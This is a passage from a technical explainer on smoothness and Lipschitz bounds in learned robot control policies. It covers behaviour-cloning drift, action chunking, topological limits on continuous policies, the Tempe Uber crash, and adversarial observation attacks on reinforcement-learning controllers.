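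A smooth policy is almost linear close to the path, so the argument about a applies to it. Noise that does not depend on the state cannot help either, because two runs with the same noise but slightly different starting points still move apart at the same rate.

### Simulations of the hard case

Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a four-dimensional version of plant A, using 8,192 demonstrations, and ran the policies for up to 32 steps. As training with ordinary behaviour cloning went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error on the plant rose. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these did not build up, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy.

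A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually refining random noise, drifted less than ordinary cloning. Executing its actions in blocks of four or eight reduced the drift further. These simulations show that standard training can fail in the way the theorem predicts. However, the simulated plant was built to be difficult, so the results don't show how often the failure occurs on real robots.

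### Dropping the premises

If the plant may be unstable without control, the error can double at every step until it reaches a fixed limit. No algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone can prevent this, even if its policies are random, abrupt or have memory. The number of state variables the construction needs grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, and 37 are enough for 50 steps.

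Behaviour cloning with a smooth policy avoids the problem if the expert stabilises the plant and the demonstrations are well spread, meaning that the recorded states vary smoothly in every direction around the path. The execution error then grows at most in proportion to the horizon H, even when the plant is unstable by itself.

Dropping the restriction on the imitator can also help. Suppose the plant follows xₜ₊₁ = ±1.2xₜ + uₜ, and the sign is fixed but unknown. With u = kx, the growth factor is k + 1.2 or k − 1.2, and for any k at least one of these has a magnitude of 1.2 or more. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that avoid this:

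- A policy can alternate between −1.2x and +1.2x. The wrong choice multiplies the deviation by 2.4 in magnitude, and the right one then removes it completely. From 0.01, the deviation reaches at most 0.024 before falling to zero.
- A policy can pick one of these two actions at random. The chance that any deviation remains halves at each step, but five wrong choices in a row multiply it by about 80.
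- A policy can choose the sign according to the size of x, using bands that become ever narrower towards zero. It is deterministic but extremely steep near the target.
- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the plant's first movement and then cancel the deviation.

The first three methods are designed to make large, abrupt corrections, which smoothness penalties discourage. They show that the theorem's restriction on policies matters, but few engineers would use them to control a motor.

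### Supplying the missing corrections

A more practical remedy is to train the imitator with information that the demonstrations lack. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a term to the behaviour cloning loss that penalises differences between the imitator's Jacobian and the expert's. In the first example, this would pull the slope from 0.2 towards −0.4.

Their analysis uses a tube around the expert's path. With the expert's slope, the 0.9 plant halves deviations at each step, so action errors of at most δ move it at most 2δ off the path. The plant therefore stays within a distance r of the path if the imitator's action error is at most r/2 everywhere in that tube. Suppose the error is e on the path and the two slopes differ by d. The error at the tube's edge is then at most e + dr, and the condition becomes

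e + dr ≤ r/2.

If d is below 0.5, a tube of radius e/(0.5 − d) satisfies the condition. For example, e = 0.01 and d = 0.1 give a radius of 0.025. The faulty imitator had d = 0.6, so no tube satisfies the condition for any positive e.

When the expert is more robust, training has to match fewer derivatives of its policy. If the effect of an action error shrinks faster than the error, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that matching the expert's actions closely enough is sufficient. If the effect shrinks only in proportion to the error, as in this example, their proof also requires the first derivatives to match. For less robust experts, training must match higher derivatives and use more demonstrations. In their simulations of a ten-dimensional plant, each version of the method began to perform worse near the robustness level the theory predicts.

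In tests on simulated robots, with neural-network experts trained by reinforcement learning, first-derivative matching performed nearly as well as or better than DAgger, a method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in states the imitator has reached. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) develops a version of derivative matching intended to remain reliable and safe when conditions differ from those in training.

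This does not contradict the lower bound, because the expert's derivatives are extra information. A computer can calculate them for a neural-network expert, but not for a person. Comparing the expert's actions at nearby states gives an estimate instead, but someone must collect those actions.

Noise injection collects similar information during the demonstrations. The computer adds a small random disturbance to the expert's action before executing it, but records the original action. If a disturbance moves the 0.9 plant to x = 0.1, the expert responds with −0.04, and that single recording rules out a slope of 0.2.

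*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that injecting noise this way prevents errors from growing exponentially, even on unstable plants, provided that the expert stabilises the plant and that the plant and policies are smooth. The noise does not have to reach every possible state, because it enters the plant through the same motors as the action errors and so explores the directions in which those errors would push the plant.

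Demonstrations should record the action the expert intended, because recording the disturbed action teaches the imitator to copy noise. On Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot, this mistake ruined the policy when the noise was large. The demonstrations should also include some runs without noise, because on a nonlinear plant the disturbances can shift the average path away from the one the expert would normally follow. With both precautions, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger without querying the expert further. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the main practical obstacle, which is that random disturbances may be undesirable in delicate manipulation.

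### Executing actions in blocks

Action chunking, in which a policy predicts a block of actions and executes several before taking a new observation, needs no extra data. It can prevent errors from compounding on a plant that is stable by itself, because the policy reacts less often to the effects of its own errors.

The faulty imitator on the 0.9 plant shows how. To predict a block of actions, a network must implicitly predict how the state will change. Suppose the imitator has the wrong slope, 0.2, but predicts that the deviation will halve at every step. From a deviation of x, it plans the actions 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on.

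| Steps executed before looking again | Deviation at the end of the block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10x |
| 2 | 1.09x |
| 4 | 0.95x |
| 8 | 0.64x |

With blocks of four or more steps, the plant's own stability outweighs the bad actions, and each block ends closer to the path than it began. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for blocks above a fairly short minimum length, the total execution error is at most a constant times the training error, and that the constant does not depend on the length of the task. The proof assumes that the imitator would stabilise some simulated plant, which need not resemble the real one. Standard training does not enforce this assumption.

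On the 1.2 plant, by contrast, an uncorrected deviation grows more than fourfold in eight steps. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference in experiments. On Tool-Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, executing slightly longer blocks greatly increased success. Predicting longer blocks but executing only the first action did not have the same benefit. On Half-Cheetah, which is unstable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance.

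Tool-Hang suits chunking because the policy outputs positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. The system the policy is controlling, which is the arm together with this controller, is therefore stable. The contractive imitation policies described earlier go further by planning the whole motion from the starting position.

Stability may not be the main reason chunking works on robots. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to the use of older observations. An action predicted from an earlier state can be more accurate than one predicted from the current state, because the plant has had less time to drift early in a task. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tests another explanation, that human demonstrators respond to earlier events, which a policy that sees only the present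 cannot reproduce.

The explanations are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues accept that others may contribute. But their Tool-Hang expert was a deterministic network that used only the current state, so human habits cannot account for the benefit there. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) gives a way to check the stability explanation on a particular task. The test disturbs one action by a typical prediction error, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and measures whether the deviation grows or shrinks.

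### What generative policies add

Diffusion policies are one type of generative policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in several steps, whereas regression policies predict the action directly. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found little support for the idea that randomness or steeper responses explain the success of generative policies on robots, even though generative policies drifted less on the hard plant.

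A comparison of the two types on 28 benchmarks used the same network designs and changed only how the network produced its actions. The generative policies did more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, mostly those requiring high precision. On Tool-Hang, removing the random starting noise lowered the generative policy's success rate only from 80 to 78 per cent.

Pan and colleagues also measured how strongly the policies responded to changes in their observations. They generated nearby states by slightly disturbing the robot's action, so the test covered only states the robot could physically reach. The table gives the average sensitivity over 100 states. This average estimates typical local Lipschitz constants but does not bound the global one. Push-T is a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, and Kitchen involves several household tasks.

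| Task and input | Regression | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, state | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, state | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, state | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-Hang, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

The generative policies were smoother in every case, so their advantage does not come from extreme steepness, which can let a policy avoid the lower bound. The table also does not show that smoothness caused their success. On Push-T, the generative policy was at most half as sensitive as the regression policy, but the two performed about equally well.

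To isolate the cause, Pan and colleagues built a two-step policy that is deterministic at run time. The network first predicts an action, then takes 0.9 times that action as input and predicts an improved one. During training, the second step instead receives 0.9 times the expert's action plus a little noise, so the network learns to correct imperfect first predictions. This policy performed roughly as well as the generative policies. Training with noise but only one step was no better than regression, and using two steps without noise was worse.

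The two-step policy and the generative policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations as regression. They did better in states slightly off the demonstrated path, where their actions stayed closer to the kinds of action the expert takes nearby. Pan and colleagues have no theory that explains why.

### What the lower bound implies for smoothing

A smooth imitator can drift because the demonstrations do not contain the expert's corrections, and a smoothness penalty does not supply them. The theorem does not imply that smoothness causes the drift. Every expert in it is smooth, and a smooth imitator that copied the expert both on and off the path would not drift.

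On plants A and B, a smoothness penalty sets to zero whatever the demonstrations leave undetermined. The smoothest policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly is u = −0.6y and v = 0, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.6. Under this policy, x shrinks by 10 per cent a step on plant B but grows by 40 per cent a step on plant A, faster than under the compromise policy.

A stronger penalty would also shrink the response to y. Plant A becomes stable again only when the coefficient's magnitude falls from 0.6 to below about 0.07, which removes almost nine-tenths of the demonstrated response. A slope limit then has to bias the policy to restore stability, and that stability comes from the plant.

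Making the policy rougher does not always help either. The theorem guarantees a minimum error that is capped at 1/(ML²), and this cap falls as the imitator's slope limit rises. But the actual error can exceed the minimum, and a steep policy with the wrong correction can drift even faster.

Smoothness becomes an advantage with better data. The guarantees for well-spread demonstrations and for noise injection both require a smooth imitator, because smoothness limits how far the policy can differ from the expert between recorded states. The smoothness penalty is therefore most useful when the demonstrations include recoveries from small deviations, because the policy can then extend those corrections to nearby states.

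## Tasks in which the right action changes abruptly

Some tasks defeat a smooth policy however good its training data, because the correct action jumps between states that lie close together.

### Driving towards a post

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a post, and its policy chooses a steering command based on the vehicle's sideways offset from the post's centreline. Commands run from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left), and any command between −0.5 and 0.5 ends in a collision. A vehicle a metre to the left of the centreline has no room to cross to the other side, so it must steer left, while a vehicle a metre to the right must steer right.

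As the offset moves from one side to the other, a successful policy's command must go from −0.5 or less to 0.5 or more. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous policy must output zero at some offset in between, and from there the vehicle drives straight into the post.

A slope limit widens this bad point into a band of offsets that lead to a collision. If the command can change by at most 2 per metre, it needs at least half a metre to rise from −0.5 to 0.5, so the band is at least half a metre wide. Halving the limit doubles this minimum width.

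A real policy picks a new command many times on the way, which narrows the band of starting positions that lead to a collision. Suppose the command is now a sideways speed in metres per second, the post blocks a strip 1 metre wide, and the vehicle reaches it after 3 seconds. If the policy's slope is at most L, the gap between two vehicles that start side by side grows by at most a factor of e^(3L). The vehicles that arrive inside the blocked strip must then have started in a band at least e^(−3L) metres wide, which is 2.5 millimetres for L = 2 and 22 centimetres for L = 0.5. No finite slope removes the band, and stronger smoothing widens it.

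In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if the possible starting positions include a ring around an obstacle and the goal is a region to one side, a continuous policy must fail from at least one of them, whichever algorithm trained it. The policy moves the ring as an unbroken loop, and the whole loop can't reach the goal without part of it crossing the obstacle, just as a rubber band around a pole can't be pulled off sideways. If every vehicle has room to pass on the left, a continuous policy can send them all that way, but some then take a much longer route.

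Zou and colleagues trained simulated cars to drive around a stationary obstacle. Their method, MUPO, assigns weights to several candidate actions and executes the one with the largest weight, so the action jumps when a different candidate's weight becomes the largest. MUPO and a standard algorithm with a continuous policy earned similar returns, and both looked safe from random starting positions. But when the car started within a centimetre of the centreline, the continuous policy steered almost straight ahead and broke the safety limit. Random tests had missed these failures because the failing positions covered less than a centimetre.

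They repeated the comparison with a wheeled robot moving at 0.3 metres a second. The continuous policy avoided the obstacle when the robot started from either side but hit it from the centre, while the MUPO policy avoided it from every starting position. MUPO also uses spectral normalisation, the layer-by-layer slope limit described earlier, but this does not prevent the jump, which comes from choosing between candidates.

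### Parking a cart

Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, explains that a policy may need to jump even where there is no obstacle. One of the examples is a shopping cart, which can roll at speed v and turn at rate r but cannot slide sideways. If its position is (x, y) and its heading is θ, then

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = r.

A driver can bring the cart to any position and heading by moving back and forth, as in parallel parking. But Roger Brockett proved in 1983 that no continuous policy can do this reliably if it chooses v and r from the current state alone.

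By Brockett's condition, a continuous policy that depends only on the current state can make a target stable only if the plant can produce every sufficiently small rate of change, in every direction, from states near the target. With one state variable, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. The state must rise when it is below the target and fall when it is above, so a continuous policy has to produce every small rate in between.

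The cart fails the condition because it cannot move purely sideways near a target with heading 0. Such a motion needs dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt slightly above 0. Near the target, cos θ is close to 1, so dx/dt = 0 requires v = 0, which makes dy/dt 0 too. The result applies to every policy with a finite Lipschitz constant, however large.

Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, show that no continuous policy can make the cart settle even into a looser target, a small solid ball of states around the parking position. For safety, they prove that if the permitted states form a solid ball, no continuous policy can push the cart inwards from every point on the boundary.

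A smooth policy can park the cart if it also receives the time as an input, because it can then command different movements from the same state at different times. This input would not help with the post, because the vehicle's final position would still depend continuously on its starting offset.

Sontag gives another plant that a continuous policy can stabilise, but only with an infinite slope:

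dx/dt = x + u³.

The policy u = −∛(2x) turns the plant dx/dt = x + u³ into dx/dt = −x, which converges to the target at zero. If a policy instead outputs zero at the target and has a Lipschitz bound of γ, then |u³| is at most γ³|x|³, which is too small to offset x when 0 < |x| < γ^(−1.5). With γ = 2, the plant moves away from the target from every nonzero state within 0.35 of it.

### Turning a body to face a target

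Rotation causes a similar problem. *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* (Bhat and Bernstein, 2000) proves that no continuous policy can make a rotating body settle stably at a target orientation from every starting state.

A policy might control a body that turns about one axis and should face 0 degrees. From 10 degrees on either side, the policy should turn the body back towards 0, so the torque has opposite signs at those two positions. If the torque varies continuously with angle, it must also be zero somewhere on the long arc between them, through 180 degrees, and a body at rest where the torque is zero stays there.

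The proof also covers recurrent policies whose internal memory changes continuously. However, there can be very few starting states from which a policy fails. Bhat and Bernstein mention a controller for a spinning top that works from every direction of the top's axis except one. A slight disturbance would move the axis away from that direction, though perhaps slowly.

A controller that always turns the body the same way would bring it to its target from anywhere, but a small push past the target would send it round a whole turn. A controller that counts full turns and applies a torque proportional to the total angle would turn a body back twice if it started at rest after two extra turns, even though it already faced the right way. Engineers call this unwinding. Measuring the angle only between −180 and 180 degrees prevents unwinding, but makes the torque jump at 180 degrees.

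### Noise at the switching point

A policy that jumps between actions can also fail, because noise near the switching point can make it switch back and forth. Suppose the vehicle steers fully left (+1) whenever its measured offset is positive and fully right (−1) whenever it is negative. Each measurement has an independent error, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 metres. At a true offset of x within that range, the vehicle steers left with probability ½ + 5x, so its average command is 10x. Noise has therefore made the policy continuous again on average, with a slope of 10 per metre and an average command of zero on the centreline. The vehicle will probably wander off the centreline in time, but it may reach the post first.

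de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, showed this failure in a learned controller. They trained a simulated vehicle to pass an obstacle by choosing among five steering commands, then added errors of up to 0.1 to its measured sideways position. From 0.15 to either side, it passed safely. From the centreline, it crashed. In a similar test, a policy for turning a point around a circle got stuck opposite its target. *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization* makes the same point in theory: discontinuous policies cannot be fully robust to measurement errors, because they may chatter at the jump.

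De Priester and colleagues remedy this by adding one bit of memory, which records whether the vehicle is passing on the left or the right, and making that bit hard to change. This is hysteresis, meaning that the switching point depends on the choice already made. For example, a vehicle passing on the left might switch only when its measured offset falls below −0.15. With measurement errors of at most 0.1, the true offset would have to be below −0.05, and a vehicle that starts on the centreline and steers left never reaches such an offset.

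To build such a controller, they first train an ordinary policy and find the states where its trajectories split. They then simulate the plant backwards from those states to define two overlapping regions, and train a separate policy in each. The controller switches policies only when the measured state leaves the current region, so the overlap must be wider than the noise. Under the same noise as before, the new controller passed the obstacle from all five starting positions tested, and near the centreline the side it took depended on the initial value of the bit. These simulations were simple, but they show that a controller can combine smoothness with abrupt decisions. Neither policy has to learn a jump, so a designer could smooth both without smoothing the switch between them.

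The memory must keep a choice for as long as the task needs it, which a contracting memory may fail to do. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) combines this kind of switching with learned camera perception for mobile robots. Holding each action for a while can also help. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* applies a discontinuous policy to Brockett's parking problem and recomputes the action only at separate sampling times, which lets the plant tolerate small observation errors.

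A policy can also choose a side at random, but it must then keep to that choice, because left and right cancel out if it draws again at every step. Generative policies make random choices naturally, but a slope limit still restricts them. In the one-command version of the post task, each random draw gives a continuous function of the offset, so with a slope limit of 2 per metre, each draw fails over a band of offsets at least half a metre wide. Randomness can move this band between attempts but can't shrink it. If starting offsets are spread evenly over the 2 metres, at least a quarter of attempts end in a collision.

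### Fast flight and contact

Smoothness and good performance can conflict even where no theorem requires a jump. The fastest way to fly a drone between two points is usually bang-bang control, with the motors switching between their limits. Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, trained networks to imitate computed optimal flights that minimised

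(1 − ε)T + ε ∫ ‖u‖² dt,

where T is the flight time and u holds the four motor commands. With ε = 1 the drone saves energy and the commands vary smoothly. With ε = 0 it minimises time alone. In one example, this cut the flight from 1.65 to 1.2 seconds. Each network learned from 10,000 flights, with the same design and amount of training.

| Weight on energy, ε | Mean error in motor commands |
|---|---|
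| 1 | 1.12% |
| 0.5 | 1.43% |
| 0.1 | 3.35% |
| 0 | 8.37% |

Origer and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the switches, whose steep slopes are hard for a network to approximate. This is the same difficulty in fitting a steep expert that was described earlier, but here it arises without any smoothness penalty. At ε = 0.1 and below, the drone had trouble flying stably even in a simulation without disturbances.

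Steepness only partly explains the instability. A motor already at its limit has no spare power for corrections, so the same error does more harm in fast flight. More data or a larger network could reduce the errors but would not restore the spare power. Giving energy some weight in the objective makes the flight longer, but it helps with both problems because it makes the best action change more smoothly. Smoothing the policy then degrades performance less.

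Contact also calls for abrupt changes. When a walking robot's foot lands, the leg must stop swinging and start to carry weight, and a gripper must stop closing once it touches an object. The slope the policy needs depends on its sensors. If a force sensor jumps from 0 to 50 newtons at contact, a policy with a slope of 0.02 per newton can change its command by 1. A policy that receives only positions has to make the same change over a fraction of a millimetre, which requires a steep slope. A penalty on the difference between successive actions discourages the change in both cases.

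One approach is to change what the policy commands. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) compares policies that command only the pose (position and orientation) of a robot's gripper with hybrid policies, which can also control force. The task was inserting a part into a hole 8 millimetres wide, with errors of up to 7.5 millimetres in the hole's reported position. The pose policies searched jerkily, repeatedly making and breaking contact. The hybrid policies had less than half the break rate of the pose policies. With the largest position errors, they succeeded in nearly 40 per cent of trials, about 10 percentage points more than the pose policies. However, VICES, a method that adjusts the arm's stiffness, did about as well as the hybrid policies, so the results do not show that an explicit switch to force control is necessary.

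### The Tempe crash

Braking for a pedestrian is another action that must sometimes begin abruptly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the vehicle's software handled changes in its perception output.

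The software classified each object its sensors detected, then predicted the object's path from its class and past positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. It labelled objects of unknown class "other" and treated them as stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as this woman was doing.

Uber had also added a rule called action suppression. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

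If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not on the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other, stationary | None |
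| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling in the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling in the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Emergency; suppression begins |
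| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Suppression ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because of a planned right turn. It covered about 19 metres during the one-second suppression and hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, and found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

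Engineers wrote the suppression rule by hand rather than using a trained regulariser, so the crash is not evidence about how smoothness penalties behave. It does show the danger of damping a response to compensate for unreliable perception. The delay applied to real emergencies as well as false alarms, and in this crash it used up most of the time left before impact.

The limit on how fast braking could change was a limit on temporal smoothness. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles an hour, while the gradual build-up would have left it above 30.

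Late braking might even have prevented the crash. The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the simulations, because the slower car gave her time to move clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

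Uber's software had already lost more than four seconds before suppression began, because it discarded the woman's past positions whenever it reclassified her. Her movement across the road would have been informative however she was classified. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the suppression and raised the limit on the rate of change of braking to 20 metres per second cubed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Most of that gain must have come from better tracking, since the old software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

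Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the suppression, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour. Storing past positions makes the prediction steadier without suppressing braking.

Hysteresis also delays a change of action, but in the post example the vehicle is safe on whichever side it keeps to. In Tempe, the software kept the vehicle driving towards the pedestrian during the one-second delay.

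## From a bound on sensitivity to a guarantee of safety

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a sensor error can move a policy's action. It takes further assumptions to conclude that the plant will not hit anything. The full argument has four premises:

1. Every sensor error has a size of at most e.
2. The policy's Lipschitz constant is at most L, so a sensor error shifts the action by at most Le.
3. The closed loop turns action shifts of that size into a deviation of at most gLe from the path the plant would follow with perfect sensors.
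4. With perfect sensors, the plant always stays further than gLe from every hazard.

The plant therefore never reaches a hazard. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt a premise.

With the policy u = −0.7x, for which L = 0.7, the plant xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ from earlier sections halves its state at each step. A unit disturbance to every action can move the state by at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so g = 2. Sensor errors of up to 0.1 can therefore move the state by at most 2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.14. If the plant starts at 2, it is safe with a wall at 2.2, where the margin is 0.2, but the argument gives no guarantee with a wall at 2.1, where the margin is only 0.1.

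### Errors larger than the assumed bound

A sensor's data sheet describes its noise in normal use, so it does not cover a broken gyroscope, a camera knocked out of place or a hand in front of the lens.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such faults matter by testing seven vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The models completed 79 to 97 per cent of tasks with a simulated arm under normal conditions, but averaged 40 to 63 per cent across 22 kinds of disturbance. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, reducing each model's success rate to a third of its normal level on average.

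*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the robot's hardware and setup. Average success across eight models fell from 93 per cent to 77 per cent at the middle severity and 51 per cent at the highest. At the middle severity, moving the main camera nearly halved success. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success fell from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent after modest changes to conditions such as the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting position.

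The benchmarks gave different results for errors in the gripper's reported position. These errors cut success to 39 per cent of its normal rate in Chen and colleagues' tests but had no effect in Cui and colleagues', although both teams tested versions of the models π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. The difference is probably due to the size of the errors or how each team applied them. All these figures measure task failures, which are not necessarily dangerous.

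A designer can assume a larger e, but the margin in the fourth premise must then grow in proportion. Redundant sensors are often better. If a drone carries three gyroscopes and uses the middle reading, one gyroscope can fail in any way and the error still stays within e, because the middle reading cannot lie outside the range of the two working ones. Redundancy does not help when the sensors share a fault, such as fog in front of every camera.

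### Distance between images

An error bound for a gyroscope has a clear meaning in degrees per second. But for a policy that takes camera images, the pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how much the scene has changed.

A harmless change to an image can be larger, measured by Euclidean distance, than a vital one. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a moving cloud that brightens every pixel by 0.1 changes the image by √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. If a distant pedestrian covers 100 pixels and differs from the road by 0.5 in each, removing the pedestrian changes the image by √(100 × 0.5²) = 5, half as much.

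A Lipschitz bound of 0.01 would limit the effect of the cloud to 0.1 and that of the pedestrian to 0.05, so the policy could not brake for the pedestrian. Measuring distance by the largest change in any single pixel ranks these two changes correctly, but it also gives the largest possible distance, 1, when the camera shifts by one pixel across a black-and-white edge.

The alternative is to bound the error after perception. A separate network estimates the pedestrian's position, and the policy takes that estimate as its input. A bound of half a metre on the position error has a clear physical meaning, but someone must show that the perception network meets it, which includes showing that the network does not miss the pedestrian altogether.

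### Small errors chosen by an attacker

Random tests can make a policy look much safer than it is, even when every error stays within e. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared random errors with errors chosen to do harm. In their setting, an adversary can change the policy's observations within a fixed limit but cannot change the plant.

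They designed two attacks. One searches for the permitted observation that changes the policy's action most. The other first learns to predict the future reward of each action, then searches for an observation that leads the policy to choose an action with low predicted reward. Their defence is a smoothness penalty on the largest change in action over all permitted observations, whereas the spatial term of CAPS penalises the change at one nearby state sampled at random. The table gives average rewards for PPO on simulated robots.

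| Robot and policy | No error | Random error | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper, with penalty | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 |
| Walker, ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker, with penalty | 4,487 | 4,475 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, with penalty | 6,401 | 6,208 | 4,690 |

Random errors hardly affected the ordinary policies, but adversarially chosen errors of the same maximum size reduced their reward by more than three-quarters. The penalty helped in every case, though the Hopper policy still lost two-thirds of its reward. Simply training on attacked observations worked badly. On Hopper, one policy trained this way earned a reward of only 174 even without an attack.

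The damage done by one attack is only a lower bound on what is possible, because a better attack may do more. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore trains the attacker by reinforcement learning too, alternating with training the policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) surveys later attacks, including one that exploits correlations over time, and notes that even agents trained to be robust remain vulnerable in some directions.

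*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attacks also work on a physical robot, a small wheeled one that drives around an indoor track. The robot's policy receives 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, plus the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker had no access to the network. It used recordings of normal driving and practice in a matching environment to learn an imitation of the policy, a model of the robot's motion and a score for how unlike safe driving a state looks. It then chose small changes to the observation that should lead to high scores.

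The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random errors of the same maximum size and in all 20 runs without errors. Fan and colleagues changed the numbers inside the perception software and did not try to fool the camera, so a real attacker would first need access to that software.

Their simulations also show that a policy can become less safe with little loss of reward. On a driving task with a speed limit, the attack raised the average number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The return measured progress, and speeding did not reduce it.

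A smoothness penalty of the kind Zhang and colleagues proposed was the most effective defence. On a task in which a car must circle without crossing a boundary, the best version cut the number of unsafe steps under attack from 96.8 to 0.8. But on a drone task, regularised training reduced the return from 1,137 to 553 when there was no attack.

These results are also the strongest reason to want a proved bound. A bound that holds for every error up to e covers errors chosen by an attacker as well as random noise, and no amount of random testing can do that.

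### Why a penalty does not secure the bound

Smoothness penalties act only at sampled states, so they do not establish a value of L. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) therefore distinguishes defences that improve test results from methods that prove a minimum level of performance.

An agent can perform well under attack even when its robustness cannot be proved. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Pong and allowed an attacker to change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. They then calculated the share of moves that they could prove no such attack would change. One regularised agent may have been robust, since it scored the maximum of 21 points with and without the attack, but its certified share was zero.

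Networks with a built-in bound avoid this problem, although a bound obtained by multiplying per-layer bounds can be far too loose. Another option is to calculate a bound while the policy runs. If errors are at most e, the true state lies within e of the current reading. A verifier can bound the policy's action over that region, which limits the current action error without a global L. Zhang and colleagues note that efficient methods make this only a constant factor slower than running the network. The controller then needs a fallback for when the bound is too large.

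### Lipschitz behaviour cloning

Wu and colleagues try to go directly from a Lipschitz bound to a guarantee about performance. The value V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward it expects from state s. Their certificate Θ is the largest drop in value, over all starting states, that any adversary can cause by shifting each observation by at most e. For a deterministic policy, they prove that

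Θ ≤ αLe, with α = [L_r + γ R_max L_P/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

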